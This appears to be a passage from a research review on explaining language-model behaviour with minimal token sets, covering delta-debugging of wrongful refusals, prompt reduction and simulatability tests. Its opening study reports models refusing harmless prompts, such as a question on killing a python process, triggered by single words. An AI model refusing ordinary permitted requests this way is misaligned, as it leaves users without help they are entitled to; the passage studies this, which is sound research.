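Nobody seems to have repeated Feng and colleagues' human test on a current large language model. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that their warning still applies, but that minimal sets from large models often make more sense than "did".

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions to answer or refuse a prompt. They used delta debugging to cut each wrongly refused prompt down to a fragment that the model still refuses, but answers if any one word is removed. In the harmless question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the fragment is "kill", and the model answers the question if "kill" is replaced with "terminate".

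All the fragments Zhou, Zhang and colleagues analysed for GPT-5, a 2025 model, were about sensitive topics, unlike a question reduced to "did". But GPT-5 itself named the groups of fragments, so the analysis did not test what people can learn from them. Rewriting only the fragment ended fewer than half of GPT-5's refusals on one benchmark and most of them on another, where the prompts were shorter. A longer prompt can contain a second trigger, and then the fragment is a sufficient set but not a flip set. The researchers warn against treating a fragment as the only cause.

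Sensible words also survived in a study of prompts that contain worked examples. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on turning programming requests into logical expressions. On average, they could delete 65.3% of the characters in the examples without changing the output. The output depended mostly on the labels and logical expressions, while ordinary prose could be deleted. The researchers accepted a shortened prompt only if it gave the right output again on a second run, which guards against lucky results. However, the task was not classification, and a damaged prompt is much less likely to reproduce several exact expressions by accident than one of two classes.

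*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), which covers both masked and left-to-right language models, notes that keeping only the important words often produces ungrammatical sentences and irregular model behaviour.

Whether token sets are useful is a separate question, and the most direct recent evidence is discouraging. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) explained the answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

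| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Adding a second token made almost no difference, and a third helped only slightly. Hong and Roth suggest that single words lack the context needed to predict the model's output. This supports showing a small set of tokens within its sentence, or searching over sentences when the text is long. The test put tokens at a disadvantage, though, because a word that settles one question may be irrelevant to the next. The tokens also came from an importance ranking, so a set that a search chose for its joint effect might do better.

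The predictor was a language model, so the results are limited evidence about people. One model's reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other models' answers, so part of the gain probably came from help with the question itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) investigates this problem with three language models as predictors and three families of explanation. It hypothesizes that the predictors rely mostly on their own judgment of the likely correct answer, and much less on the explanations. Explicitly telling them to imitate the model under study generally made their predictions worse.

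Zhou and Shah argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation brings a practical benefit. For flip sets, researchers could give two groups of developers the same misclassified texts, show the sets to only one group, and count the planted faults each group finds. Adding a third group that sees random sets of the same size would help determine whether any benefit came from the tokens themselves or just from highlighting.
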